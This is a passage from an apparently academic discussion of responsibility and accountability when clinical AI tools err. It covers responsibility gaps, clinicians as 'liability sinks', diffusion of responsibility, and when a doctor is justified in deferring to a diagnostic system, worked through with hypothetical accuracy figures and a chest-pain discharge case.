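### Control and knowledge

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter trace the control and knowledge conditions back to Aristotle and qualify both. Losing control does not excuse someone who lost it recklessly, and ignorance does not excuse someone who was negligent in not finding out.

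Habli and colleagues apply the conditions to the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 features from a patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each four-hour period. When they wrote, its developers had tested it only on past records. A clinician would make the final decision, and they accept that she has both control and knowledge for that decision. But they call this only half the picture, because the system has already interpreted the data for her.

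The system can also interpret the data in ways that neither she nor its developers intended. Electronic records don't capture the fluid that a patient loses through skin and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. It might also base a recommendation on a freak blood result that a clinician would attribute to a mishandled sample. The developers could not build every such consideration into the system, which limits their control as well as hers.

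In the chest-pain case, the junior doctor controlled the discharge but not the score. She also didn't know how the system had weighed this patient's findings, or how often it was wrong about patients like him, so she met neither the control condition nor the knowledge condition for the score. For the discharge, Habli and colleagues' concession about knowledge looks too generous, because she knew that she was sending him home on the software's advice but not how risky that was.

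The developer chose the data and the design, and perhaps the threshold for recommending discharge. It did not control what the doctor noticed, what she typed in or what she did with the result. It knew roughly how many heart attacks the system would miss but not which ones, and its engineers may be unable to explain this score even afterwards.

The hospital bought the system, wrote it into the guideline and decided how many doctors were on duty. It could have required a second blood test before any discharge, so it had a good deal of control over whether a wrong score harmed anyone. But its managers knew less about the system than the developer did and less about the patient than the doctor did.

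Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the conditions for being responsible for an AI system's decisions. This conclusion is limited to the system's decisions. If the panel asks who is responsible for the low score, the doctor, the developer and the hospital do not robustly meet those conditions. But if it asks about their own conduct, the doctor could have phoned the consultant, the developer could have tested the system on more patients like this one, and the hospital could have told its staff about the system's weaknesses. The responsibility gap is much smaller for how people sold, installed and relied on the system than for the score.

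Habli and colleagues also describe a dilemma for the clinician. The system adds little if she works out her own opinion every time, but she has even less control and knowledge if she accepts its advice blindly. Checking her own opinion against the system's helps only when the two agree, and the junior doctor's opinion did not match. The dilemma omits a third option, which is to treat a disagreement as a reason to get another opinion or another test. A system that reliably identified the cases that needed either would be useful even if nobody ever deferred to it.

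*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist in a similar position. He thinks a tumour may be malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has perhaps disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong. He doesn't recommend a biopsy, the tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have followed his own opinion.

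Some people argue that such a case leaves no gap because nobody did anything wrong. If hospitals accept a system that is right 97.5 percent of the time, they have agreed to tolerate errors in the other 2.5 percent. Lang and colleagues reply that people who argue this assume that meeting the standard of care is morally enough. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that anybody is to blame, and an error within the agreed margin may just be bad luck. The family could still ask why the hospital accepted that margin and what it did to catch the errors within it.

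Lang and colleagues also suspect that people put all the blame on the radiologist because he and the system worked on the problem together and the system cannot be blameworthy. They find this strange, because working with someone else would normally be a reason to blame him less. That isn't always so, since two surgeons who botch an operation together may each deserve full blame. They are more convincing when they add that a responsibility gap excuses the radiologist only from what falls inside it. If he had a duty to seek another opinion, he still has to answer for not doing so.

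### Blame for the person nearest the harm

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2019 M. C. Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human operator protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises her as arguing that this can allow a faulty system to stay in place. The paper also cites Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight generally fails to fix the flaws in controversial government algorithms, while making the algorithms look legitimate and shielding their vendors.

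Smith and colleagues think that clinicians are already in this position. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which produced a ranked list of treatments for cancer patients. Its selling point was that it could process more evidence than any clinician. Yet an IBM consultant said that "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do" and that it only makes recommendations. The doctor would be responsible for following a recommendation that harmed a patient, and also for rejecting a good one.

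Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about legal liability in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from everyone else involved with an AI system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The paper's declaration of interests lists Lawton as "a potential liability sink"; he runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford.

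Lawton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends starting a patient on insulin. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. Under NHS England guidance, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to the driver of a partly self-driving car. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. No driver could have taken over safely in that time, but they think a British driver would probably be liable.

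The clinician is also the easiest party to sue, for reasons of evidence and product law. Her employer usually pays, but only after someone establishes that she was at fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in serious incidents can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, or even die by suicide. Some recover partly by learning what they did wrong. A clinician who cannot find out why the AI system erred may learn only to distrust it or switch it off.

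A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, thinks clinicians in many African health systems are especially exposed. Staff shortages make it easy to rely on software, and developers have often built that software with data that poorly represent local patients. A hospital can keep a clinician formally in charge while her judgement has less and less influence on decisions, and she then answers for reasoning she did not write or control.

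None of this measures how often clinicians take the blame for AI errors. Lawton and colleagues predict how claims would turn out, and Mussie's argument is conceptual. The junior doctor is also an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because she could have acted on her suspicion. The doctor in Holm and colleagues' original case is a better example, because that doctor had no such suspicion.

### Diffusion instead of a gap

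In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) think the word "gap" draws attention to the wrong problem. They argue that when medical AI contributes to a harm, people can usually attribute responsibility to several parties, but there is no settled way to do so. They call this diffusion of responsibility.

They illustrate it with a "digital tumour board". In an ordinary tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to plan a cancer patient's treatment. The digital version is a neural network for breast cancer trained on physicians' past decisions. It compares the patient's data with those of earlier patients and scores radiation, surgery and systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body). It also lists similar past cases for physicians to compare.

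Suppose the system recommends surgery over radiotherapy for a patient whose general health makes surgery risky. Her clinician disagrees but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before, and the operation does her serious harm. Bleher and Braun find diffusion at three levels:

- **Causal:** the error might have come from the historical data, the learning process or the way somebody used the system, and even its designers may struggle to trace it.
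- **Moral:** the candidates include the clinician, the developers, the company that supplies the system, the hospital, and even the people whose data it uses.
- **Legal:** a German hospital already divides responsibility between the head physician, who directs a department, and the management, which answers for staff and equipment. A patient can also sue the attending physician personally for malpractice.

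The danger is the bystander effect, in which several people could act but none feels responsible enough to do so. Bleher and Braun think a gap results when people manage the diffusion of responsibility badly, and that using AI does not make one inevitable. Managed well, diffusion might even divide responsibility more fairly than before.

This fits the conduct of the people in the chest-pain case, where the panel has too many candidates rather than too few. It is less convincing for another of Bleher and Braun's examples, in which the tumour board runs as intended and its users make no mistakes, but the historical data lead it to recommend worse treatment for some group of patients. Bleher and Braun ask who is to blame but don't name anyone. If nobody could have known about the bias, considering more people won't identify a culprit, although it might identify somebody who ought to explain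 the harm and repair it.

Bleher and Braun propose ways for people to monitor and control the system, participation by those it affects, and what they call fault management. For the chest-pain system, hospital staff could watch its error rate, and patients and junior doctors could help decide how the department uses it. If a patient were harmed, a complaints service would try to establish the cause. Bleher and Braun also want this service to be a place where people can recognise what the patient has suffered and perhaps forgive a mistake.

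### The developer's share

Smith and colleagues argue that developers are already responsible for part of the harm. In their view, a party is responsible for a consequence if it acted voluntarily and the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. Nobody forces a company to make medical software, but clinicians are less free. In their example, a hospital has bought a system on the advice of a national body, the clinician's insurer expects her to use it, and her patient asks for it.

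Smith and colleagues discuss foreseeability using a real model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. In the records used to train it, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them so aggressively. The model therefore rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. No hospital used it, but a clinician who trusted it on a busy night might have sent home a patient with asthma who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues think the clinician and the developer would then share responsibility, since neither had made sure the patient was correctly classed as high-risk.

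Systems that keep learning are harder to predict. A developer may be unable to foresee a particular output, but it can foresee that some outputs will be wrong in ways nobody expected. Smith and colleagues call these outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable". They argue that telling users to check every recommendation discharges only some of the developer's responsibility, because it can also foresee that clinicians will check imperfectly, particularly when it sells the system as able to notice things they can't.

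Their proposal would require work from everyone involved before the system reached a patient. The developer would have to identify how the system could cause harm in a real clinic, reduce the risks and explain why it had left any unaddressed. It would also let outside clinicians examine the system, put it through clinical trials and allow the results of the review to be reported openly. Developers, clinicians and hospitals would agree on criteria for dividing responsibility after an incident and on how to share the cost of compensation. Clinicians would still answer for reckless decisions and for following obviously dangerous advice.

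Smith and colleagues considered regulating individual software engineers as professions regulate doctors, but it would be nearly impossible to tell whose work had led to a given recommendation. They would instead hold the company collectively responsible. At the inquiry, someone from the company would have to explain how it had tested the system on patients like this one and what it had done about the heart attacks the system missed.

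The argument's weakness is that foreseeability is an easy test to meet. A thermometer maker can foresee that some of its thermometers will give false readings. Smith and colleagues concede that a developer that takes its duty seriously may well protect itself against liability for the harms it foresaw. If the developer tested the system properly, the hospital monitored it and the doctor had no reason for doubt, their argument may leave nobody responsible for what happened to the patient.

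### Taking on responsibility without fault

Lang and colleagues propose that, in cases like this, the parties voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. They call this "responsibilization" and describe it as "forced supererogation", supererogation being conduct that goes beyond duty. Their proposal divides responsibility among clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and the companies that employ them, whereas other proposals pass all of it to one party.

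Two of the gaps they identify help to show which responsibilities could be divided. In an anticipatory gap, nobody is responsible for anticipating when, where or for whom the system will be wrong, and for preventing the resulting medical error. In an explanatory gap, nobody is responsible for explaining the outcome to the patient or his family. In the chest-pain case, the hospital, the manufacturer and the doctor could each take on some of this work without admitting fault. The hospital could do much of the anticipatory work by checking every week which discharged patients had come back with heart attacks. The manufacturer could promise to investigate each case. The doctor could explain the decision to the patient in person, with an engineer on hand for the questions she couldn't answer.

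People already accept something like this outside medicine, as Kiener's example of the lorry driver shows. But on Kiener's conditions, the doctor and the hospital owe the patient an explanation even without responsibilization, so it adds most when applied to programmers and their employers, whose obligation to this patient is less certain.

It is hard to see how anyone could force a company to accept responsibility voluntarily. The company does no wrong by declining unless it already had a duty to accept, in which case the responsibility was never really voluntary. A hospital could get around this by buying a system only if the manufacturer signed an undertaking to accept responsibility. The manufacturer would be free not to sell, but once it had signed, the hospital could hold it to the undertaking.

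### Joint accountability

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) adds a third party to Bovens's actor and forum, the principal, who entrusts the actor with a task. Here the principal is the patient, who entrusts his care to what looks to him like a single service, although different organisations may collect the data, build the model and treat him. Each organisation has its own overseers, but no body oversees the whole chain. Information also gets lost as the work passes between them, which makes it easy to find a scapegoat.

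They divide accountability into three tiers. At the product tier, each party answers for the data, model or treatment plan it produced. At the process tier, each party answers for how it worked, using logs, records of its trade-offs, and audits. At the decision tier, they want clinicians and the team that built the AI to be jointly accountable, because the system shapes clinicians' decisions and clinicians cannot fully understand or control it.

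In the discharge case, the manufacturer would bring its test results and development records to the inquiry. It would also have to give doctors explanations they could use while the patient was still in the department. Bagave and colleagues value explanation tools mainly as a way for the two groups to share information, and they don't think such tools can produce accountability on their own. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework empirically and that it remains unclear how much accountability the parties can share. Joint accountability also needs a forum that can call both parties, but a hospital panel or medical tribunal may have no power to summon a software company, in which case the doctor would again be the only one to attend.

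### Giving the doctor more control

Lawton and colleagues would also change the software so that it predicts the effects of different options without recommending one. In most current designs, the clinician can accept or reject a recommendation, and rejecting it amounts to switching the system off for that patient. The chest-pain system could instead estimate the patient's risk if he went home now and his risk if he stayed for a second blood test. The doctor could then discuss both figures with him, and Lawton and colleagues think she could more comfortably accept liability for a decision she had made herself.

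Chiodo and colleagues make a similar distinction between "trivial monitoring", where a person can only stop the machine or let it finish, and "involved interaction", where the two pass the work back and forth. The current chest-pain system is close to trivial monitoring. More involvement would give the doctor more influence and more chances to catch a mistake, but they warn that it also makes the process harder to predict and to explain afterwards. Others would still have to answer for the decision under a better design. If the system gave the doctor a prediction instead of a recommendation, and the doctor relied on it when it underestimated the risk of sending the patient home, the developer would still have to account for the error.

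Habli and colleagues would give safety engineers more of the work. Developers of safety-critical technology often write a safety case, which is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. Habli and colleagues think a fixed safety case is not enough for medical AI, because clinical practice and the system can change. They want developers and hospitals to update it with evidence from actual use. They also want some agreement, before a hospital installs a system, on how much loss of control and understanding is acceptable.

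### Shared by many and owed by none

Critics can object that these remedies will make things worse. The junior doctor at least knows she has to answer for the decision. If the hospital, the manufacturer and the engineers all share responsibility, each can send the patient to one of the others.

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, offer some evidence for this view. They interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, physicians and researchers, about healthcare systems that companies market as able to carry out tasks with little supervision. They describe an "accountability vacuum" in which developers say their systems are only tools, the organisations that install them point to the vendors' promises, and clinicians carry the liability whatever they do. They conclude that responsibility is spread so widely that it effectively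 belongs to no one.

The interviews support part of this view. The quoted passages are mostly about what "agentic" means, how to evaluate these systems and whether to trust them. None describes a harmed patient going from one office to the next. One professor said that surgeons are "on the hook", so somebody is responsible in at least one sense. There could still be a gap, because a clinician may take the blame while nobody gives the patient the explanation he is looking for.

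The best reply is that parties can share responsibility by each answering for its own actions, which is what Smith and colleagues have in mind. This differs from splitting a restaurant bill, where friends divide one debt and each can hope that the others will cover it. The doctor owes the patient an explanation of why she set her suspicion aside. The hospital owes him an explanation of why its guideline allowed a discharge after a single blood test, and of why it told staff that the system was better than a cardiologist without telling them where it was weak. The manufacturer owes him an account of how often the system misses heart attacks in patients like him. No party owes him less because the others also owe him something, and the hospital can't meet the manufacturer's obligation.

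Bagave and colleagues' decision tier is more vulnerable to the objection because the clinician and the developers answer for the same thing. Bagave and colleagues could borrow an idea from joint loans, where the lender may demand the whole sum from either borrower and let the two settle up. The patient could then ask either the hospital or the manufacturer for the full account, and whichever one was asked would have to get the missing parts from the other.

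Both replies depend on the parties making arrangements before the harm. The parties would need to write down who answers for what, name a person at each organisation, and give one forum the power to question all of them. If they waited until after the discharge, each would have lawyers and a reason to say as little as possible, and the objection would probably be right.

Even with good arrangements, the patient might get less than he could have had from the consultant, who could at least have explained why he thought this particular patient's pain was muscular. The manufacturer can tell the patient how often its system is wrong, the hospital can explain why it accepted that error rate, and the doctor can explain why she trusted the system. But if the system is opaque, none of them can tell him why it rated him as low-risk. They can admit that, and the hospital can start requiring a second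 blood test before a score that nobody can explain overrides a doctor's suspicion.

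## When a clinician is justified in deferring to a system

The panel cannot fairly judge the junior doctor for setting her suspicion aside until it decides whether her employer's assurance about the software gave her good reason to follow the software. If it did, she may have done nothing wrong. Otherwise, the panel might sympathise with her but still find that she made a mistake.

### What an authority does to your own reasons

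In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz explains practical authority with the example of an arbitrator. Two people who cannot settle a dispute ask a third to decide it, and she does so by considering the reasons on each side. If the two then reconsidered those reasons to see whether they agreed with her, they might as well not have asked. Her decision "pre-empts" the reasons it rests on, meaning that it replaces them rather than being added to them as one more consideration.

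Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). A person can have good reason to think she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the question out herself. On this account, the authority's belief then replaces her own reasons for and against. A doctor who treated the chest-pain system this way would stop considering the pain, the ECG and her own suspicion once she read that a heart attack was unlikely.

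There is a serious argument for a clinician deferring to a system without weighing its answer against her own, although doing so sounds reckless. Suppose the system is right more often than she is. If she compares the two answers each time and follows whichever seems better supported, she is letting the less reliable judge choose between them. Every time she overrules the system on her own judgement, she brings her record closer to what it would have been without it.

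The rival view is that an authority's judgement is evidence, perhaps very strong, which we should weigh with everything else we know. Jennifer Lackey, who defends such a view, compares experts to advisers. She objects that somebody who has put her own reasons aside cannot notice when the expert says something outrageous. If a fault made the chest-pain system recommend discharge for a man with no pulse, no doctor would ignore the missing pulse. Zagzebski's side can reply that a source is not an authority when it fails so obviously, so its recommendation does not replace the doctor's own reasons. But the doctor has to keep looking at the patient to know whether the system has failed in this way, which makes the two views closer than they first seemed.

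Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, follow Arnon Keren in defining an epistemic authority as a source whose statements give us a reason to disregard our other evidence. They think medical AI should rarely have this authority, because clinicians usually have to weigh its output against other facts about the patient. They allow a few exceptions, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease in images.

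### Authority without reasons

Unlike the arbitrator, the chest-pain system can't explain its output when asked, and Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that this disqualifies it from replacing anyone's reasons. Funer's example is a patient in 2021 who has read about rare blood clots after Covid vaccination. His doctor tells him how likely the side effects are, where those figures come from and what they mean for someone like him. He can't check her medical knowledge, but he can ask for her reasons and judge whether they are coherent. Following Keren, Funer holds that only someone who responds to reasons can give another person a reason that pre-empts that person's own. An opaque system provides a figure for its accuracy but no reasons that anyone could question.

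In deciding what to believe, a clinician seems justified in replacing her own estimate with a reliable instrument's result if the question is narrow and the instrument has a good record. The instrument doesn't seem to need the ability to respond to reasons. A laboratory analyser lacks that ability, yet when the laboratory reports a patient's potassium level, the doctor accepts the result rather than averaging it with her own guess.

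Funer's second argument is better. A doctor who adopts an output that she cannot connect with anything else she knows loses her epistemic authority on that point, because her training no longer helps her interpret it. The patient came to her for an expert's judgement, but she can only pass on the output. Even if it is right, she can't tell him why it applies to him or help him fit it to what he cares about.

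Alex London thinks critics ask too much when they expect software to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years with little idea how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. He concludes that we should test whether a system is accurate and worry less about explaining it. Funer accepts that medicine often lacks causal explanations, but points out that many clinical decisions also depend on the patient's values, which an accuracy figure doesn't reflect. He proposes that the more a decision affects a patient's life, the better the doctor should understand the recommendation. Opaque software might then be acceptable for a narrowly medical question, much as a clinical guideline is, but not for deciding whether to continue life support.

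In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma took a position closer to London's. They argued that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if there are good indicators from outside the algorithm that the system is reliable. But they also held that algorithms only provide input and cannot determine how anyone should act on it, so a doctor who is justified in believing a score must still decide, on other grounds, what to do about it.

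Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, describes a "discretionary authority" that a system could have without justifying its answers. A clinician hands over a question that no rule settles in advance, because she expects the system to answer it well and thinks it ought to, given what it is for. The people who built and deployed the system, not the system itself, owe it to her to make it perform, even if they never meet her. Nickel compares her trust to that of someone quarantined at home who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels. He contrasts his view with that of Ferrario and colleagues, for whom trusting a system just means no longer checking it. On their view, he says, a clinician whose trust proves unwise is the only one to blame.

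Nickel's picture of a clinician granting authority doesn't quite fit the emergency department, where managers granted it and the junior doctor had to live with it. But he gives four questions for judging whether trust in a system is sound, and they work well in her case:

1. **Over what question does the clinician give the system discretion?** The chest-pain system answers two, namely how likely a heart attack is and whether the patient should go home.
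2. **Are there good reasons for doing so?** Greater accuracy than hers would be one. Nickel also accepts practical reasons, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions across a ward.
3. **Are those reasons available to the clinician?** She had heard her employer's assurance but had seen no figures.
4. **Is the discretion limited in scope?** It isn't if a low score is enough to send somebody home, because that also depends on how bad a missed heart attack would be.

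The first two answers could justify her in believing the score, but the last two give her reason to be careful about discharging anyone based on it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Each patient has one of two conditions, and a doctor and a system each judge which one. The doctor is correct for 80 of every 100 patients, and the system for 90. Their errors are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong.

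| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 26 patients. The system is right about 18 of these and the doctor about 8. If she always defers, 90 patients get the right diagnosis instead of 80, but she gives up a right answer 8 times and has no way of knowing which 8. If she overruled the system in a random half of the disagreements, 85 patients would get the right diagnosis on average. The argument for replacement is that always deferring gets more diagnoses right.

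The same figures also support weighing. Before the doctor compares the two answers, she should be 90 percent confident in the system's. If they agree, she should be about 97 percent confident, because they are right in 72 of the 74 cases where they agree. If they disagree, she should be only about 69 percent confident in the system's answer (18 out of 26). The system's answer is still the likelier one, so on either view she should follow it if she has to choose on the spot. But if she can order a test or phone somebody, being only 69 percent confident is a good reason to do so, and she would miss that reason if she had put her own opinion out of her mind.

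Suppose the doctor sends all 26 disagreements to a colleague who is also right 80 percent of the time and judges independently. The colleague will judge 20.8 of them correctly on average, which brings the total to 92.8 correct diagnoses per 100 patients. The colleague keeps 6.4 of the 8 right answers that the doctor would have lost by always deferring, but wrongly backs the doctor in 3.6 of the 18 cases where the system was right. The net gain over always deferring is 2.8 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, and each extra one takes about nine consultations.

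A clinician who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve on it, because the system is right about only 69 percent of the patients in dispute, while she is right about 80 percent. This assumes that the disputed cases are no harder for her than the rest. If her accuracy on them falls below 69 percent, the hospital would do better by always deferring.

The gain also shrinks if the colleague has seen the system's answer. If she adopts it in half of the disputed cases and judges the rest herself, the total is 91.4, and half of the gain is lost. If she adopts it every time, the total is 90, and the hospital has paid for 26 consultations that gained nothing. The loss is greater if she knows the doctor's answer and sides with the doctor out of loyalty. If she does so in more than about 22 percent of the disputed cases, the second opinion does more harm than good. She should therefore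 see the patient's findings before she sees either answer.

Independence can also fail earlier, for example if the system learned from diagnoses made by doctors who share the clinician's blind spots. Suppose the clinician and the system are as accurate as before but are both wrong about 6 patients instead of 2. They would then disagree about only 18 patients, and an independent colleague would bring the total to only 90.4. They would agree on the wrong diagnosis in 6 of the other 82 cases, and nobody would be looking for an error.

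### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" much like the policy in the example. A physician makes her own diagnosis before the AI system gives one. She can go ahead if the system confirms her diagnosis, but if it contradicts her, she must get a second opinion from another physician. Under this rule, the junior doctor could not have discharged the patient until someone else had assessed him.

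Kempt and Nagel's argument for the rule is mostly about responsibility and only partly about accuracy. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons and either may persuade the other. Kempt and Nagel treat them as epistemic peers, whose opinions start with equal weight. A doctor can't persuade a diagnostic system with reasons, and she can't find out why it gave its diagnosis. Explanation tools are of limited help because they show which features mattered but leave her to interpret them using her own assumptions. She can then neither dismiss the system's diagnosis nor argue with it, so only she has to justify her judgment.

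Kempt and Nagel use an analogy to argue that a clinician shouldn't simply defer to a system. They imagine a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They say that we would not allow the doctor to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This is less obvious than they suggest. If the colleague's note said that the patient was having a heart attack, the doctor ought to act on it at once, since the colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be right. The analogy does support the weaker conclusion that the doctor herself would have to answer for relying on the note.

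Kempt and Nagel also discuss the claim that a doctor who follows a certified, highly accurate machine is less responsible for a resulting error. They reply that she must still make her own diagnosis, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for any mistake. Having nobody responsible would be bad, but that doesn't show that she is responsible. They make an exception for places with no doctor, where they think getting some diagnosis matters more than distributing responsibility carefully.

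The rule works only if the doctor commits to a diagnosis before she sees the system's output. In a companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel warn that a physician could look at the output first and then construct a diagnosis to match, which would leave no disagreement and no second opinion. They suggest designing systems that respond only after the doctor has given her diagnosis. The guideline in the emergency department lacked this safeguard, since it had her enter her findings but not her own diagnosis.

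Pozzi and colleagues have several objections to the rule. A second opinion takes time, which matters in an emergency. The second physician may recommend a third option, and even if the two physicians agree with each other, they may still disagree with the system. The rule also treats agreement as safe, although the doctor and the system could agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "false confirmation". It accounts for only 2 patients in the original example but 6 in the version where errors overlap.

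These are reasons to adjust the rule more than to abandon it. A hospital could have a senior colleague review a random sample of the agreements and could skip the second opinion when waiting is more dangerous than either treatment. The other ways of resolving a disagreement also have drawbacks. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* points out that letting the algorithm decide is fast and consistent but may ignore context, and that patients aren't equipped to decide between a doctor and a machine.

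People also disagree about whether software can give a second opinion. Clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* variously compared AI to a more expert colleague, a peer and a less expert colleague. A patient in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* thought AI's advice was just data, like a reading from a heart monitor. Kempt and Nagel's rule is compatible with his view, because the system is used to decide when a doctor needs a second opinion and a person gives that opinion.

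### The case against a single policy

Pozzi and colleagues don't think any one policy can settle disagreements between clinicians and AI. They test three policies (deferring, overruling and asking for a second opinion) on an invented case. A 75-year-old man with a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease has sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of his lungs. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but they could make him bleed, and doctors are unsure whether clots this small always need treating. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose. His physician, Dr Parker, would rather monitor him closely without treatment.

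One of their arguments against deferring is that PE-TER and Dr Parker have different information. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard that he is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience. They also think that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment.

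Pozzi and colleagues direct their argument against overruling at laws and guidelines that require a human to be able to override the system, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization. These texts give clinicians the power to override without specifying when to use it. A doctor who always overrode the system would lose whatever it could have added. Pozzi and colleagues mention a 2015 rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after somebody overrode a computerised safety system. They admit that comparable medical cases are hard to find and that researchers have barely studied the question.

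On this view, Dr Parker should ask what she and PE-TER disagree about. They might be using different evidence or weighing the same evidence differently. They might even be applying the same value to different dangers, since PE-TER's full dose guards against the clot and her monitoring guards against bleeding. She could repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. PE-TER's recommendation might prompt her to settle on a short course of blood thinners.

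This is good advice about treatment, where there are usually more than two options and the patient's wishes matter. But a compromise isn't automatically safer. A short course could cause a bleed in a patient who needed no treatment, or undertreat one who needed the full dose. The argument is also weaker for a purely diagnostic question. The man with chest pain either was or wasn't having a heart attack, whatever he preferred. His preferences did matter in deciding whether he should go home, which is another reason to keep the two questions separate.

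Pozzi and colleagues complain that the rules on overriding leave too much to the clinician's discretion, but they conclude that hospitals should not have a standard procedure for disagreements. That leaves even more to her discretion. Dr Parker is experienced and may manage well without a procedure, but a junior doctor with a queue of patients needs at least a default that she can depart from for a stated reason. If a rule required her to get a second blood test or a second opinion before discharging anyone she is worried about, it would also protect her from managers who ask why she didn't follow the software.

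### Deferring on ethical questions

Some researchers also want software to give ethical advice. Many large hospitals have clinical ethicists, whom staff can consult when they are unsure what they ought to do. Attempts to automate this work go back at least to MedEthEx, a prototype that Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006. In 2022, Lukas Meier and co-authors published *Algorithms for ethical decision-making in the clinic*, a proof of concept for an adviser called METHAD. METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which some points stand for values, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, and the connections between points have different weights.

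Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe AI programs that make ethical recommendations as still in development and argue that hospitals should presume against using them. In their account, developers give a program cases with proposed treatments that ethicists have labelled by consensus as permissible or problematic. The program looks for a pattern that fits the labels, and the developers then test it on new cases.

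They base their main example on a patient one of them met while working as an ethicist. A 17-year-old boy had been HIV positive since birth and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life. During a hospital stay for something minor, tired of medical routines, he began refusing the drugs. He clearly understood his condition. The nurses were distressed that he might become seriously ill, but also by the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist agreed with them that it is sometimes right to override a refusal, especially if a single dose will save a life. But this patient would need the drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and they could only help him in the long run if he cooperated. With this reasoning, the staff could explain to his family and to their colleagues why his case was different.

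Now suppose the nurses had consulted a program instead. Byrnes and Robinson present its authority as a dilemma:

- **The advice is optional.** The program recommends respecting the refusal. The staff were already unsure, and its verdict gives them no better understanding of the case. They will follow it if they were leaning that way and ignore it if they weren't, so there was little point in asking.
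- **The advice is binding.** The program recommends forcing the drugs on him twice a day. The cause might be a gap in its training data, a design fault or a typing error by the staff. They have doubts but must comply, so nothing prevents a bad recommendation from being carried out. Nobody is likely to identify the error either, and it may become standard practice.

A hospital could ask its ethicists to check the program's advice, but they would have to review each case themselves, and managers would be buying the program mainly to save money on ethicists.

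Byrnes and Robinson consider the reply that a human ethicist's advice isn't binding either, yet people still find it useful. They see two differences between an ethicist and a program. First, an ethicist gives reasons, which staff have to address if they want to go against her, and she can answer back. Second, she can ask about whatever is missing, whereas a program has only the information staff enter, so they can always discount its verdict by saying that they know more. She learns about the patient from the staff while teaching them about the ethics, so they share the decision.

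This is convincing for the programs they describe. The second difference would shrink if software could generate its own questions, as language models can. Byrnes and Robinson consider adding a language model to explain the first program's output. They compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then looks up respectable reasons online. The reasons may be good, but they aren't why he recommended it. The objection is sound when one program explains another, but it doesn't cover a language model that makes the recommendation itself.

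The first half of the dilemma resembles Raz's point about the arbitrator and leaves out the same alternative. Staff could treat the program's advice as evidence, and think again or call an ethicist when the advice is unwelcome. A hospital might need far fewer ethicists if it called them only when staff and software disagreed. But staff can disagree with the software only if they already have an opinion, and the nurses asked for help because they didn't have one.

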